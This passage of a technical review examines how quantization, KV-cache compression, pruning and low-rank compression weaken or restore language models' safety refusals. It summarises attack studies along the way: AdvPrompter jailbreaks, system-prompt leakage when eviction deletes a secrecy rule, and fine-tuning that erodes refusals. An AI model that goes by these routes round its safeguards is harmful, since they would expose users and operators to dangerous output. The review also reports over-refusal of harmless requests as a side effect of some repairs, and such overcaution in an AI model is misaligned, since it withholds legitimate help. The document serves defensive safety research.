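Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ) tries to prevent quantization from damaging safety instead of repairing the damage afterward. It rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harder than rounding weights alone because a few activations are much larger than the rest. CAQ builds on OSTQuant, which rotates and rescales activations before rounding them. For example, rotating the pair (10, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (7.1, 7.1), so the rounded values can cover a smaller range. OSTQuant applies the opposite rotation to the weights, so the output would stay the same if nothing were rounded.

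CAQ keeps these rotations and scales but chooses them with a different loss. It needs the safety-trained model, the pretrained model from which it came, and ordinary calibration text. At each position in the text, the software compares the probabilities that the two models and the compressed model give to the next token. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions match and grows when q gives a low probability to tokens that p favours. The loss is

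L = D(p_safe ‖ p_Q) over set T − α · D(p_pre ‖ p_Q) over set S

Set T contains the k tokens to which the safety-trained model assigns the highest probabilities. Set S contains the k tokens on which the safety-trained and pretrained models differ most. Within each set, the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Minimising the first term pulls the compressed model towards the safety-trained one, and the second term, which is subtracted, pushes it away from the pretrained one. The main experiments use α = 0.75 and k = 500, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. After choosing the rotations and scales, the software merges them into the weights and rounds the result.

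Suppose only two opening words matter, "I" and "Sure". The safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, while the pretrained model gives them 30% and 70%. If the compressed model is at 50–50, both terms of the loss move it towards "I", and they can push it past 80%. With α = 1, an exact match with the safety-trained model gives a loss of −0.58, while 99% for "I" gives −2.19, and the loss keeps falling as "Sure" approaches zero. This contradicts the developers' argument that an exact match minimises the loss. In practice, the rotations and scales can change the model only to a limited extent, and the choice of tokens also seems to limit the overshoot. With α = 1, a variant that used the whole vocabulary had a perplexity of 69,031, compared with 8.43 for CAQ (lower perplexity means better text prediction). A milder overshoot could make a model refuse harmless requests, which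 CAQ's main safety test would not detect.

That test is SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as offensive language, illegal activity and mental health. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | SafetyBench | Perplexity | Average on 11 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 16-bit | 50.3 | 6.14 | 67.2 |
| Safety-trained, 16-bit | 62.6 | 7.23 | 68.0 |
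| OSTQuant, 4-bit | 57.5 | 8.29 | 65.3 |
| CAQ, 4-bit | 60.1 | 8.41 | 65.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, CAQ has a safety score of 60.1, which is 2.6 points higher than OSTQuant, the best competing method. CAQ recovers about half of the safety score that OSTQuant loses, but its perplexity is slightly worse. Its lead is smaller on Llama-2-7B (49.7 against 48.9) and Qwen2-7B (66.8 against 66.5). The 60.1 is the best result from ten combinations of α and k that the developers report for Llama-3.1-8B. The other nine scored between 57.0 and 59.7, so a typical gain is probably closer to one point than to 2.6.

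A bigger problem is that SafetyBench doesn't measure refusal. A model can correctly identify an activity as illegal and still help with it. The pretrained Llama model, which has had no safety training, gets 80% of the safety-trained model's score.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse less when asked to choose a letter, using questions about biological, chemical and computer weapons. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions that Llama refused most of the time in open-ended form. Whether a model chose the right letter did not predict whether it would refuse the open-ended version. SafetyBench mostly tests judgement about what is safe rather than dangerous knowledge, but it also asks for a letter and gives the model little opportunity to refuse.

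CAQ's developers cite earlier evidence that SafetyBench scores track the safety of written answers. But quantization can lower the scores sharply with little change in the answers' safety. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety*, GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench score from 76.5 to 34.7, while the attack success rate on one set of written requests rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. CAQ's developers also ran one test of written answers, using harmful requests on Qwen2-7B, and CAQ did better than the methods they compared it with. This test is better evidence about refusals than their main result, but it covers only one model.

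### Recovering refusals lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals before compression. Q-realign is designed to restore them during quantization. It processes the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, using 200 calibration prompts, 150 of them harmful.

For each layer, Q-realign learns a scale s and a shift δ for each channel, meaning each position in the activation vector. If X is the layer's input, W its weights and B a constant that it adds, the output is

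Y = [(X − δ)/s] · [sW] + [B + δW]

Without rounding, the scale and shift would cancel out and have no effect. For example, with no shift, a scale of 5 turns an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.3 into 2 and 1.5. Both pairs have a product of 3, but they may round differently. Q-realign also learns the spacing and position of the weight grid, and the limits beyond which it clips large weights. Any recovery of safety therefore has to come from the rounding and clipping.

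Two losses guide these choices. A reconstruction loss keeps the layer's activations on harmless prompts close to what they were, which protects the skills the model gained in fine-tuning. A separation loss moves the activations on harmful prompts away from the harmless ones. The method relies on the two groups being easy to tell apart, and simple classifiers could distinguish them with more than 90% accuracy at every layer. The output is a quantized model, usually with 8-bit weights and activations.

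The developers compared Q-realign with ordinary fine-tuning and with methods that add protection during or after fine-tuning. In the table, "best rival" means the rival method with the lowest attack success rate.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned only | Best rival | Q-realign | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, film reviews | 56.5% | 18.7% | 12.7% | 94.1%, 93.0% |
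| Llama 2, school maths | 21.5% | 6.2% | 3.5% | 27.3%, 26.6% |
| Llama 2, general instructions | 44.2% | 15.0% | 8.7% | 48.3%, 47.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 67.1% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 68.8%, 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | 60.4% | 11.7% | 5.8% | 74.3%, 72.8% |

These tests use written answers, so they are better evidence about refusals than SafetyBench is. The method repaired a 7-billion-parameter model in about 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, without repeating the fine-tuning. It does require harmful prompts for calibration, and their proportion affects the result. The attack success rate for Llama 2 on general instructions was 8.7% when three quarters of the calibration prompts were harmful and 15.8% when half were.

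A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is too damaged to answer well. When the developers rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, the attack success rate fell to 2.9%, but task accuracy fell to 28.4% and the answers became less coherent. The developers call that safety score meaningless. Accuracy fell only slightly at 8 bits, so damage is unlikely to explain the main results, though counting refusals and incoherent answers separately would settle the question.

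### Tests against attackers

None of the published tests of these methods includes an attacker who adapts to the method. Chen and colleagues came closest, by varying the sampling settings and using harmful calibration data, but they did not tailor either to the repair. The Critical Weight Protection study leaves adaptive attacks to future work. CAQ's written-answer test uses a fixed set of requests, and Q-realign's developers added harmful examples to the fine-tuning data without tailoring them to the repair that followed.

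If anyone can download a model, a serious test of a safety repair would also let the attacker fine-tune the model again afterward. There is little reason to expect Q-resafe to hold up well in such a test, because it trains the quantized model to imitate the original, and the original Llama 2 fulfilled 50% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples.

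## Compressing the stored record of earlier text

Compressing a model's KV cache can make it refuse less often, even if its weights are unchanged. Operators compress the cache by rounding the stored key and value vectors or by deleting some of them, which is called eviction.

### How the cache affects the next token

To generate a token, each layer computes a query vector from the latest token and compares it with every stored key:

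Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ, divided by √d, gives each earlier token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, which the layer uses to take a weighted average of the values. The keys therefore determine how much each earlier token's value counts in the average.

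Suppose two earlier tokens score 2 and 1, which gives them 73% and 27% of the attention. If rounding alters the first token's key enough to lower its score to 1, each token gets 50%. If the software evicts the first token, the other gets 100%. Rounding slightly distorts every token's stored entry, while eviction removes some entries and leaves the rest exact.

### Refusals lost to rounding

Xu and colleagues tested cache rounding on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, leaving the weights at 16 bits. Their 1,894 prompts included 840 harmful requests from the public sets AdvBench and HarmBench. They also used a test of instruction-following, 63 prompts of their own, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with harmless ones that sound unsafe.

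Their main measure is the share of baseline refusals that turn into compliance:

flip rate = (requests refused at full precision but fulfilled after rounding) / (requests refused at full precision)

The table shows flip rates on AdvBench's 520 requests. The perplexity columns show how many times higher perplexity was than at 16 bits.

| Model | Flips, 4 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Flips, 3 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits | Flips, 2 bits |
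|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 6,900× | 80.6% | 10,700× | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 1.03× | 17.1% | 1.35× | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.6% | 1.10× | 11.4% | 2.58× | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% | 1.03× | 20.1% | 1.26× | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 1.19× | 43.7% | 4.95× | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | 1.09× | 51.6% | 9.06× | 85.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.8% | 1.03× | 2.4% | 2.40× | 87.2% |
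| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.12× | 1.7% | 4.81× | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 1.02× | 0.8% | 1.52× | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2% | 1.10× | 1.2% | 3.63× | 98.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 1.02× | 1.2% | 1.20× | 50.0% |

At 8 bits, no model flipped more than 3.2% of its AdvBench refusals. Below that, the point of failure varied widely. Qwen-2.5-7B began to fail at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B did not fail until 2 bits. The larger models failed at lower bit widths than smaller models from the same family, but all of them had failed by 2 bits.

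The paper's leading example is Mistral-7B, which at 4 bits stopped refusing 15.2% of the requests it had refused at full precision, while its perplexity rose only 3%. That flip rate overstates the net change because it counts only switches from refusal to compliance. Mistral-7B refused 328 requests at full precision, and 50 of those flipped to compliance. But its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, or six requests, so about 44 others must have flipped from compliance to refusal. Many of its decisions were probably close calls, and rounding changed them in both directions.

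When refusal rates collapsed, perplexity usually rose too. DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 48% at 3 bits, but its perplexity rose ninefold. Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity jumped from 6.5 to 1,803 at 6 bits, and the share of instruction-following tests it passed fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. An operator who checked either perplexity or instruction-following would notice. The closest case to a collapse without warning is Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits, where the refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6% while perplexity rose by a quarter. Perplexity is still a poor guide to safety, as it is for weight quantization. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose almost fivefold at 3 bits, yet the model flipped only 1.7% of its refusals.

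Broken models also make the labels harder to interpret. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 10% of the AdvBench requests but 97% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 5%. A loss of refusals alone can't explain both results. The human annotators, who counted garbled text as refusal, found almost the same AdvBench flip rate as the classifier, so the AdvBench figure looks sound. The XSTest figure may include many garbled answers labeled as refusals.

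Further damage can make a model look safer. Xu and colleagues found 16 requests that Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled when they rounded only its keys to 3 bits, but apparently refused when they also rounded its values. The fulfilled answers averaged 1,137 characters, and the apparent refusals averaged 76. The shorter answers were mostly garbled, so the model hadn't recovered its ability to refuse. In eight of the nine models in the main study, rounding the keys alone caused at least three quarters of the damage.

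### Eight-bit caches in production software

Most of these experiments simulated a compressed cache by rounding the vectors and immediately converting them back to 16 bits. Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with the cache stored in two 8-bit floating-point formats. Of 99 requests that the model refused with a 16-bit cache, it fulfilled 30 (30.3%) with the e5m2 format and 7 (7.1%) with e4m3. The simulated 8-bit cache had flipped only 0.2% of refusals.

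The formats differ in how they use their eight bits. The simulation spaced its 256 values evenly across the range. Floating-point formats use some bits to cover a wide range, which leaves fewer for precision. Between 4 and 8, e5m2 can store only 4, 5, 6 and 7, while e4m3 can also store 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. An operator who knows only that a cache is "8-bit" can't tell which error pattern to expect.

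In an abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, Xu and colleagues describe the e5m2 result as roughly 150 times worse than simulated 8-bit rounding. The ratio is shaky because 0.2% of Qwen's refusals is a single request. They also call cache quantization a production default, although vLLM's automatic setting kept the cache at 16 bits in their test. The 30 flips are still serious for anyone serving Qwen-2.5-7B with e5m2. But it was the most fragile model in the study and the only one they ran in vLLM, so the result is weak evidence about other models.

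### Why wide channels can erase narrow ones

Each position in a key or value vector is a channel, and its range is the difference between its largest and smallest values across the tokens. If a whole layer shares one scale, the channel with the largest range determines the rounding step for every channel. With b bits, that step is R/(2^b − 1), where R is the largest range.

Suppose the widest channel has a range of 8 and the cache uses 3 bits. The shared step is then 8/7, or about 1.14. A channel with a range of 1 is narrower than one step, so most or all of its values round to the same number. If that channel helped the model recognise a harmful request, that information is lost. With its own scale, the channel would have a step of about 0.14.

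Xu and colleagues turn this into a formula. If rounding errors are spread evenly, a step of Δ gives an average squared error of Δ²/12. With a shared scale, every channel has an error of R²/[12(2^b − 1)²]. With separate scales, a channel of range R_c has R_c²/[12(2^b − 1)²]. The number of bits cancels when one is divided by the other, so separate scales remove this share of the error in the safety channels:

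1 − mean(R_S²)/R²

R_S denotes the ranges of the channels that carry safety information. With R = 8 and safety channels of range 1, the result is 1 − 1/64, or 98.4%. With safety channels of range 7.2, it is 1 − 51.84/64, or 19%. Giving a wide channel its own scale helps little because the channel already uses most of the shared grid.

The formula describes numerical error, which need not translate directly into lost refusals. To measure the effect on behaviour, Xu and colleagues round one layer at a time to 3 bits and find the layer that causes the most flips. They then compare a shared scale with separate scales in that layer:

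PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with a shared scale)

Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) is the percentage by which giving each channel its own scale reduces flips. In Qwen-2.5-7B's first layer, separate scales cut the flip rate from 68.8% to 31.2%, a PCR of about 55%. Gemma-2-9B's PCR was 100%, but its worst layer had flipped only three of 56 refusals. Mistral-Small-24B's was 75% because flips fell from four to one. The paper recommends testing more prompts when the estimate is this uncertain.

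They also claim that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise than the representation as a whole. This could be true if the refusal directions carry only 0.1–1% as much energy as an average direction, because noise obscures a weak signal more easily. But they didn't measure that energy; they inferred it from the difference in vulnerability it is meant to explain. The direct measurements show a smaller effect. Rounding error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times larger in Qwen-2.5-7B than in Mistral-7B, but Qwen's total error was also 4.5 times larger.

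### Three failure modes and their repairs

Compression can erase safety information stored in channels with a narrow range of values when those channels share a scale with wide-range ones. The paper calls this "outlier-crushes-safety", and its signs are a PCR above 70% and few sensitive layers. The repair gives each group of 64 channels its own scale, which adds about 3% to the cache's memory use.

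In "outlier-as-safety", the wide channels themselves carry the safety information, so separate scales help little and PCR is below 30%. The repair is to keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. No model in the study had a PCR below 30%, though Qwen-2.5-7B, at 55%, was an intermediate case.

"Multi-layer dilution" means that many layers each contribute some of the damage, so fixing one leaves the damage from the others. When layers of Yi-1.5-9B were rounded one at a time, 33 of the 48 each flipped more than 10% of refusals on the study's own prompts. The recommended repair is either to store the worst layers in 16 bits and use group scales for the others, or to use more bits for every layer.

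These are the results on AdvBench:

| Model | Bits | Repair | Extra cache memory | Flips before | Flips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 7% | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Group scales | 3% | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | Group scales | 3% | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | Group scales | 3% | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% | 43.8% | 6.9% |
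| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | Group scales | 3% | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | Group scales | 3% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Group scales | 3% | 15.2% | 7.3% |

The repairs prevented between 52% and 97.8% of the flips. Llama-3.1-8B had only four flips at 4 bits, too few to test a repair. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on one graphics card, and the repairs slow the model by less than 1%. They also use very little memory for a large gain, particularly in Qwen and Gemma.

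The evidence that PCR can choose the right repair is weaker. The authors set its thresholds using the same models, and their choices don't always follow their rules. Yi-1.5-9B has a PCR of 50%, for which the rules suggest keeping at least one layer at 16 bits, but the authors used only group scales. They also report that PCR always predicted the right direction, but that is easy to do because finer scales nearly always reduce the error.

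Its predictions of how much a repair will help are less reliable. KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale, prevented 22.1% of DeepSeek-7B's flips at 2 bits and 22.5% of Qwen-2.5-7B's, even though the models' PCRs were 87.5% and 54.5%. The best independent test used OLMo-2-7B, from a model family not used to develop the method. Based on PCR, the recommended repair was group scales, which cut flips on the paper's own prompts from 64.3% to 1.8%. However, the usual 20 calibration prompts produced no flips, so the test had to use all 63.

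Protecting more layers from compression doesn't always help. Qwen-2.5-7B flipped 0.6% of its refusals when its first three layers were kept at 16 bits. Keeping the fourth at 16 bits as well raised the figure to 5.8%, perhaps because of a mismatch where 16-bit layers feed into rounded ones. Operators therefore have to test the exact configuration they use.

A system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator places before the user's message, can also help. A prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests cut Mistral-7B's flip rate at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%. At 2 bits, the same prompt raised the flip rate for four of nine models, including Llama-3.1-8B, from 58.1% to 74.4% in its case. The software stores the system prompt in the same rounded cache, so the extra instructions are damaged too.

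### Instructions that eviction removes

Eviction can delete parts of the system prompt. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O and TOVA keep tokens that receive a lot of attention, SnapKV keeps those that the last few tokens attend to most, and K-Norm chooses tokens by the length of their key vectors.

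When a prompt contained several instructions, the models stopped following some of them much earlier than others. This happened partly because some instructions are harder to follow from fragments, and partly because the policies deleted far more of some instructions than of others.

Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts with two parts: a task instruction and a rule against revealing the prompt. They compressed only the stored record of the system prompt, then asked the models to repeat their instructions. With little compression, the models mostly obeyed the secrecy rule. As compression increased, they began to leak the task instruction but still performed the task well. The models leaked most under StreamingLLM and SnapKV, two compression methods that had deleted much more of the secrecy rule than of the task instruction.

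At very high compression, leakage fell again because too little of the prompt was left to repeat. The risk is greatest at moderate compression, where the secrecy rule is lost but the secret remains, so tests of only light and extreme compression could miss it. Putting the secrecy rule last protected the rule better, but the models then followed the task instruction less well.

The authors' remedy, fair eviction, keeps the same proportion of each instruction:

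b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

Here n is the number of tokens in an instruction and b is the number kept. Suppose a secrecy rule has 60 tokens, a task instruction has 240, and the cache has room for 150. An ordinary policy might keep 10 tokens of the rule and 140 of the task. Fair eviction keeps half of each, 30 and 120, and uses the original policy to choose which tokens.

They also tried a whitelist, which always keeps the key words of the secrecy rule. To score both remedies, they averaged the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the gains over the original policies, averaged over compression levels from 40% to 70%:

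| Policy | Llama 3, fair | Llama 3, whitelist | Qwen2.5, fair | Qwen2.5, whitelist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.220 | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.169 |
| SnapKV | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.124 |
| TOVA | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.070 |
| H2O | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.114 |
| K-Norm | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.082 |

A gain of 0.22 could mean that leakage fell by 0.44 with no change in accuracy. Fair eviction clearly helped StreamingLLM, but several of the other gains are smaller than their reported spread, including H2O's 0.006 ± 0.013. Deleting the two instructions at similar rates isn't enough by itself. K-Norm already did this, but it still leaked because it kept the wrong tokens. Keeping half of a safety rule can also be useless if the deleted half contains the word "not". For a short, critical rule, a whitelist seems more sensible than fair eviction.

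Both remedies require the operator to mark where each instruction begins and ends. The experiments covered only system prompts compressed in advance, not caches that the software trims during a conversation. They also measured leaked prompts, not harmful answers. A safety rule in a system prompt could disappear in the same way, but refusals that come from the weights don't depend on such a rule.

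### A penalty for harmful-looking tokens

Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B with FastKV, which passes only the most important tokens to the later layers. They generated the attacks with AdvPrompter, which trains one language model to write prompts that get past another's safeguards. When FastKV kept a quarter of the tokens, the attack success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.6% for attacks written by a Llama model, and from 29.9% to 63.2% for attacks written by a Mistral model. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

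They suggest that the text the attack wraps around the harmful words draws attention away from them, so FastKV drops those words and the later layers no longer have enough evidence to trigger a refusal.

Their method, AnchorKV, changes how FastKV ranks tokens. It averages the key vectors for harmful prompts and for similar harmless ones, and treats the difference as a direction that indicates harm. On 208 new prompts, this direction separated the two groups almost perfectly. Each token's score is then

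score = a − λ · ā · h

where a is the token's original importance, ā is the average importance, h measures how far its key lies in the harmful direction beyond a threshold, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a token has an importance of 2, the average is 1 and h is 0.1, then λ = 10 lowers its score to 1. With λ = 300, the score is −28, and FastKV will almost certainly drop the token.

| λ | Attack success rate | Average score on 16 long-text tasks |
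|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain FastKV) | 68% | 47.6 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 47.6 |
| 1 | 15% | 47.5 |
| 10 | 13% | 46.6 |
| 100 | 55% | 44.8 |
| 300 | 78% | 43.7 |

A moderate penalty cut successful attacks by about four fifths and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by one point. A very large penalty made attacks succeed more often than no penalty did. Ni and Lao explain that a large penalty overrides the importance scores, so the remaining tokens no longer represent the prompt.

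It isn't clear why the method works. The paper attributes lost refusals to the removal of harmful words, but its penalty makes FastKV more likely to remove words that look harmful. Perhaps the model gives a stock refusal when most of the request is missing, which would stop the attack without preserving the original safeguard.

By default, AnchorKV exempts the 30% of tokens with the highest importance from the penalty, to protect the prompt's main content. If FastKV keeps only 25% of tokens, as in the first experiment, every token it keeps is already exempt, so the penalty would change nothing, whatever the value of λ. The results in the table must therefore come from a different retention rate or a smaller exemption.

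The attack success rates depend on a search for refusal phrases, so some of the 78% at λ = 300 could be garbled text. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) also describes cache compression lowering keyword-based refusal scores while classifier-based scores stay steady. Part of FastKV's apparent loss of safety could therefore be a change in how the model words its refusals.

The test of different penalties also used one model and one run. Ni and Lao argue that their signal is harder to manipulate than attention scores, but they did not test it against an attacker who knew about the penalty and tried to avoid it. Xu and colleagues did not test their repairs against an adaptive attacker either.

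## Pruning, low-rank compression and distillation

Pruning, distillation and low-rank compression (which replaces large tables of weights with smaller ones) can all make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Depending on which weights it removes, pruning can also make refusal more likely.

### How pruning chooses weights

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Wanda, a popular alternative, also considers the inputs that each weight multiplies:

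score = |W| · ‖x‖

Wanda scores each weight by |W|·‖x‖, where W is the weight and ‖x‖ is the overall size of its input on calibration text. A weight of 0.5 whose input has size 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.1 whose input has size 10 scores 1. Wanda would therefore remove the 0.5 weight first, whereas magnitude pruning would start with the 0.1 weight. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient, as Q-resafe does. SparseGPT estimates how much error would remain after removing a weight and adjusting the others to compensate.

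Scores like these can be low for a weight that matters only for refusals. Suppose a weight of 0.8 responds to a feature of dangerous requests. On ordinary text its input has size 0.1, so it scores 0.08 and Wanda removes it. On a dangerous request its input might have size 10, which would make the weight one of the most important in its layer.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known support for this worry in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They found that the regions of a model that matter most for safety are sparse and largely separate from those that general ability depends on. According to *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), their results show that removing as little as 3% of the parameters can compromise safety. But Wei and colleagues chose those parameters deliberately. Ordinary pruning doesn't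 target them, so it may or may not do similar damage.

Later work suggests that the effect is hard to predict from individual weights. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weight tables from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training to see which ones produced refusals. Most of the effect came from the middle of the network, and from the part of each layer that processes tokens separately (the MLP) rather than from attention. The tables' effects don't simply add up, since copying more safety-trained tables sometimes made the model refuse less.

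### What ordinary pruning does to refusals

Li and colleagues quantized their six small models and also pruned them by magnitude. In most of their tables, pruning removed 10% or 20% of the weights. The table here shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model stopped refusing and how many it started refusing. The second count is the number of changed outcomes minus the number of lost refusals.

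| Model | Lost, 10% removed | Gained, 10% removed | Lost, 20% removed | Gained, 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Light pruning changed individual decisions but barely changed how often the models refused overall. With 10% of the weights removed, the models lost 28 refusals and gained 35. With 20% removed, they lost 44 and gained 40. The largest net loss was five refusals, for Qwen-2.5-7B. Li and colleagues call this a "safety subspace collapse", which is too strong a description for these results. The totals also come from the keyword detector, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a word such as "dangerous".

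Heavier pruning weakens safety more. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) used Wanda to remove half of the language weights from six models that accept images and text. The share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled then rose by 2.8 to 15.5 percentage points.

The pruning method strongly affected how much safety Qwen2.5-VL lost. The original model fulfilled 1.9% of harmful requests. With half its weights removed, it fulfilled 14.5% when pruned with Wanda, 6.4% with SNIP and 3.1% with SparseGPT. Its average score on ordinary tasks fell from 90.8 to 88.6, 88.7 and 87.3 respectively, so someone choosing a method by that score would have rejected SparseGPT, which preserved safety best.

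Removing whole layers can be even worse for safety. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), small models from every family tested refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before losing layers and 29% to 51% afterwards. These figures come from phrase matching, which agreed with a human's labels on 92% of 240 answers and slightly undercounted refusals.

Brief retraining can bring the refusals back if the training text includes safety examples. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety text restored both behaviors with as little as one million tokens. A different recipe with no safety text produced a model that refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Someone who tested only for over-refusal would have considered the second model a great improvement.

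### Replacing a matrix with two thinner ones

Low-rank compression uses the same arithmetic as a LoRA adapter, but the thin tables replace the original weights instead of adding to them. It starts with singular value decomposition, which splits a table into simple patterns and ranks them by strength. The software keeps the strongest r patterns:

W ≈ UΣVᵀ

U and V hold the patterns, and Σ holds their strengths, called singular values. Multiplying Σ into V leaves two thin tables to store. An n-by-m table of weights then needs r(n + m) numbers instead of nm. For a 4,096-by-4,096 table and r = 1,024, that is 8.4 million numbers instead of 16.8 million.

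Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, explain how this could weaken refusals. Write the refusal vector v, the activation that triggers a refusal, as a sum of a layer's output patterns, with λₖ the amount of pattern k. If the compressed layer keeps only r′ patterns, the part it can't reproduce has squared length

‖v − v̂‖² = Σ λₖ², summed over k > r′

Suppose the refusal vector v has length 1, with a component of 0.8 along the patterns that remain and 0.6 along those that compression discards. Compression then removes 36% of the squared length and leaves a push towards refusal of length 0.8. Whether the model still refuses depends on how strong a push it needs. The argument shows only that compression could remove some of the refusal vector, not that refusals lie mainly in the weak patterns, which would have to be true for compression to harm them more than other behaviour.

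The experiments don't settle this, because Asante and colleagues mainly compressed the base version of Llama 2 13B, which had no safety training. They used three low-rank methods and measured privacy, robustness, ethics and fairness, but not whether the models refused harmful requests.

The privacy results went in opposite directions. When given text from a public collection of emails, the compressed models reproduced fewer of the email addresses that followed, and the average recovery rate fell from 4.0% to at most 0.8%. Elsewhere in the paper, 4.0% is the score for a maths-tuned model and the ordinary base model scores 1.9%, but the compressed models recovered less than either. A plausible explanation is that a smaller model has less room to store exact sequences.

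The compressed models were much more likely to repeat personal details that a user had mentioned earlier in the conversation. Compression raised the leakage rate from 5.7% to between 26% and 57% when the prompt had no example answers, and from 3.3% to between 13% and 29% when it included examples of declining to share such details.

Lost refusals can explain very little of this, although Asante and colleagues attribute it to damaged safety mechanisms. Without examples, the original model refused only 2.4% of the time, so it had few refusals to lose. With protective examples, one compressed model refused 49.0% of the time and the original 49.3%, yet the compressed model leaked seven times as much. The original may often have given an answer that was neither a refusal nor the correct detail.

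Robustness to deliberately altered text was mixed. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the original model lost 37.5 points of accuracy when attackers altered the wording. The more heavily compressed models, which kept patterns accounting for 50% of the total singular values, lost 10 to 14 points. On two other tests, some of those models lost more than the original. A model that is already inaccurate on normal text also has less accuracy to lose. One model's accuracy rose by 3 points under attack, which suggests it handled the text poorly to begin with.

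The compressed models were also worse at judging whether an action was wrong. Their performance fell by up to 40% when the prompt had no examples, and by less when it did. To test fairness, the researchers had the models predict people's incomes and compared the predictions across race, sex and age. One method, BASEL, kept the differences between groups close to the original model's, while the other two made them larger.

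### Removing weights to make a model safer

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, used pruning to reduce harmful answers. They estimated how much each weight contributed to a model's unsafe answers and to its safe ones, then removed the weights that contributed mainly to the unsafe answers. They worked through the model one component at a time and stopped after removing about 3% of the weights.

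For Mistral-7B, the method cut the share of unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.2%. It also cut the success rates of four established attacks from 46–54% to 0.7–22%. Removing the same share of weights uniformly in a single pass left 11.2% of answers unsafe and badly degraded the model, lowering its MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 2.70.

The careful version also substantially reduced usefulness, although Si and colleagues describe the loss as minimal. Mistral-7B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and its MT-Bench score fell to 7.13. In two larger Mistral models, unsafe answers fell from 24.2% and 15.8% to about 4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by 8 percentage points in each. Much of the improvement in safety may therefore come from a general shift towards refusing.

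*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers some evidence that pruning can target harmful output specifically. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weights it linked to producing harmful text and to refusing overlapped by only 0.02%. This is evidence against a single shared set of weights, but it doesn't show that the two functions are independent, because two small random sets would also barely overlap.

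### Putting safety weights back

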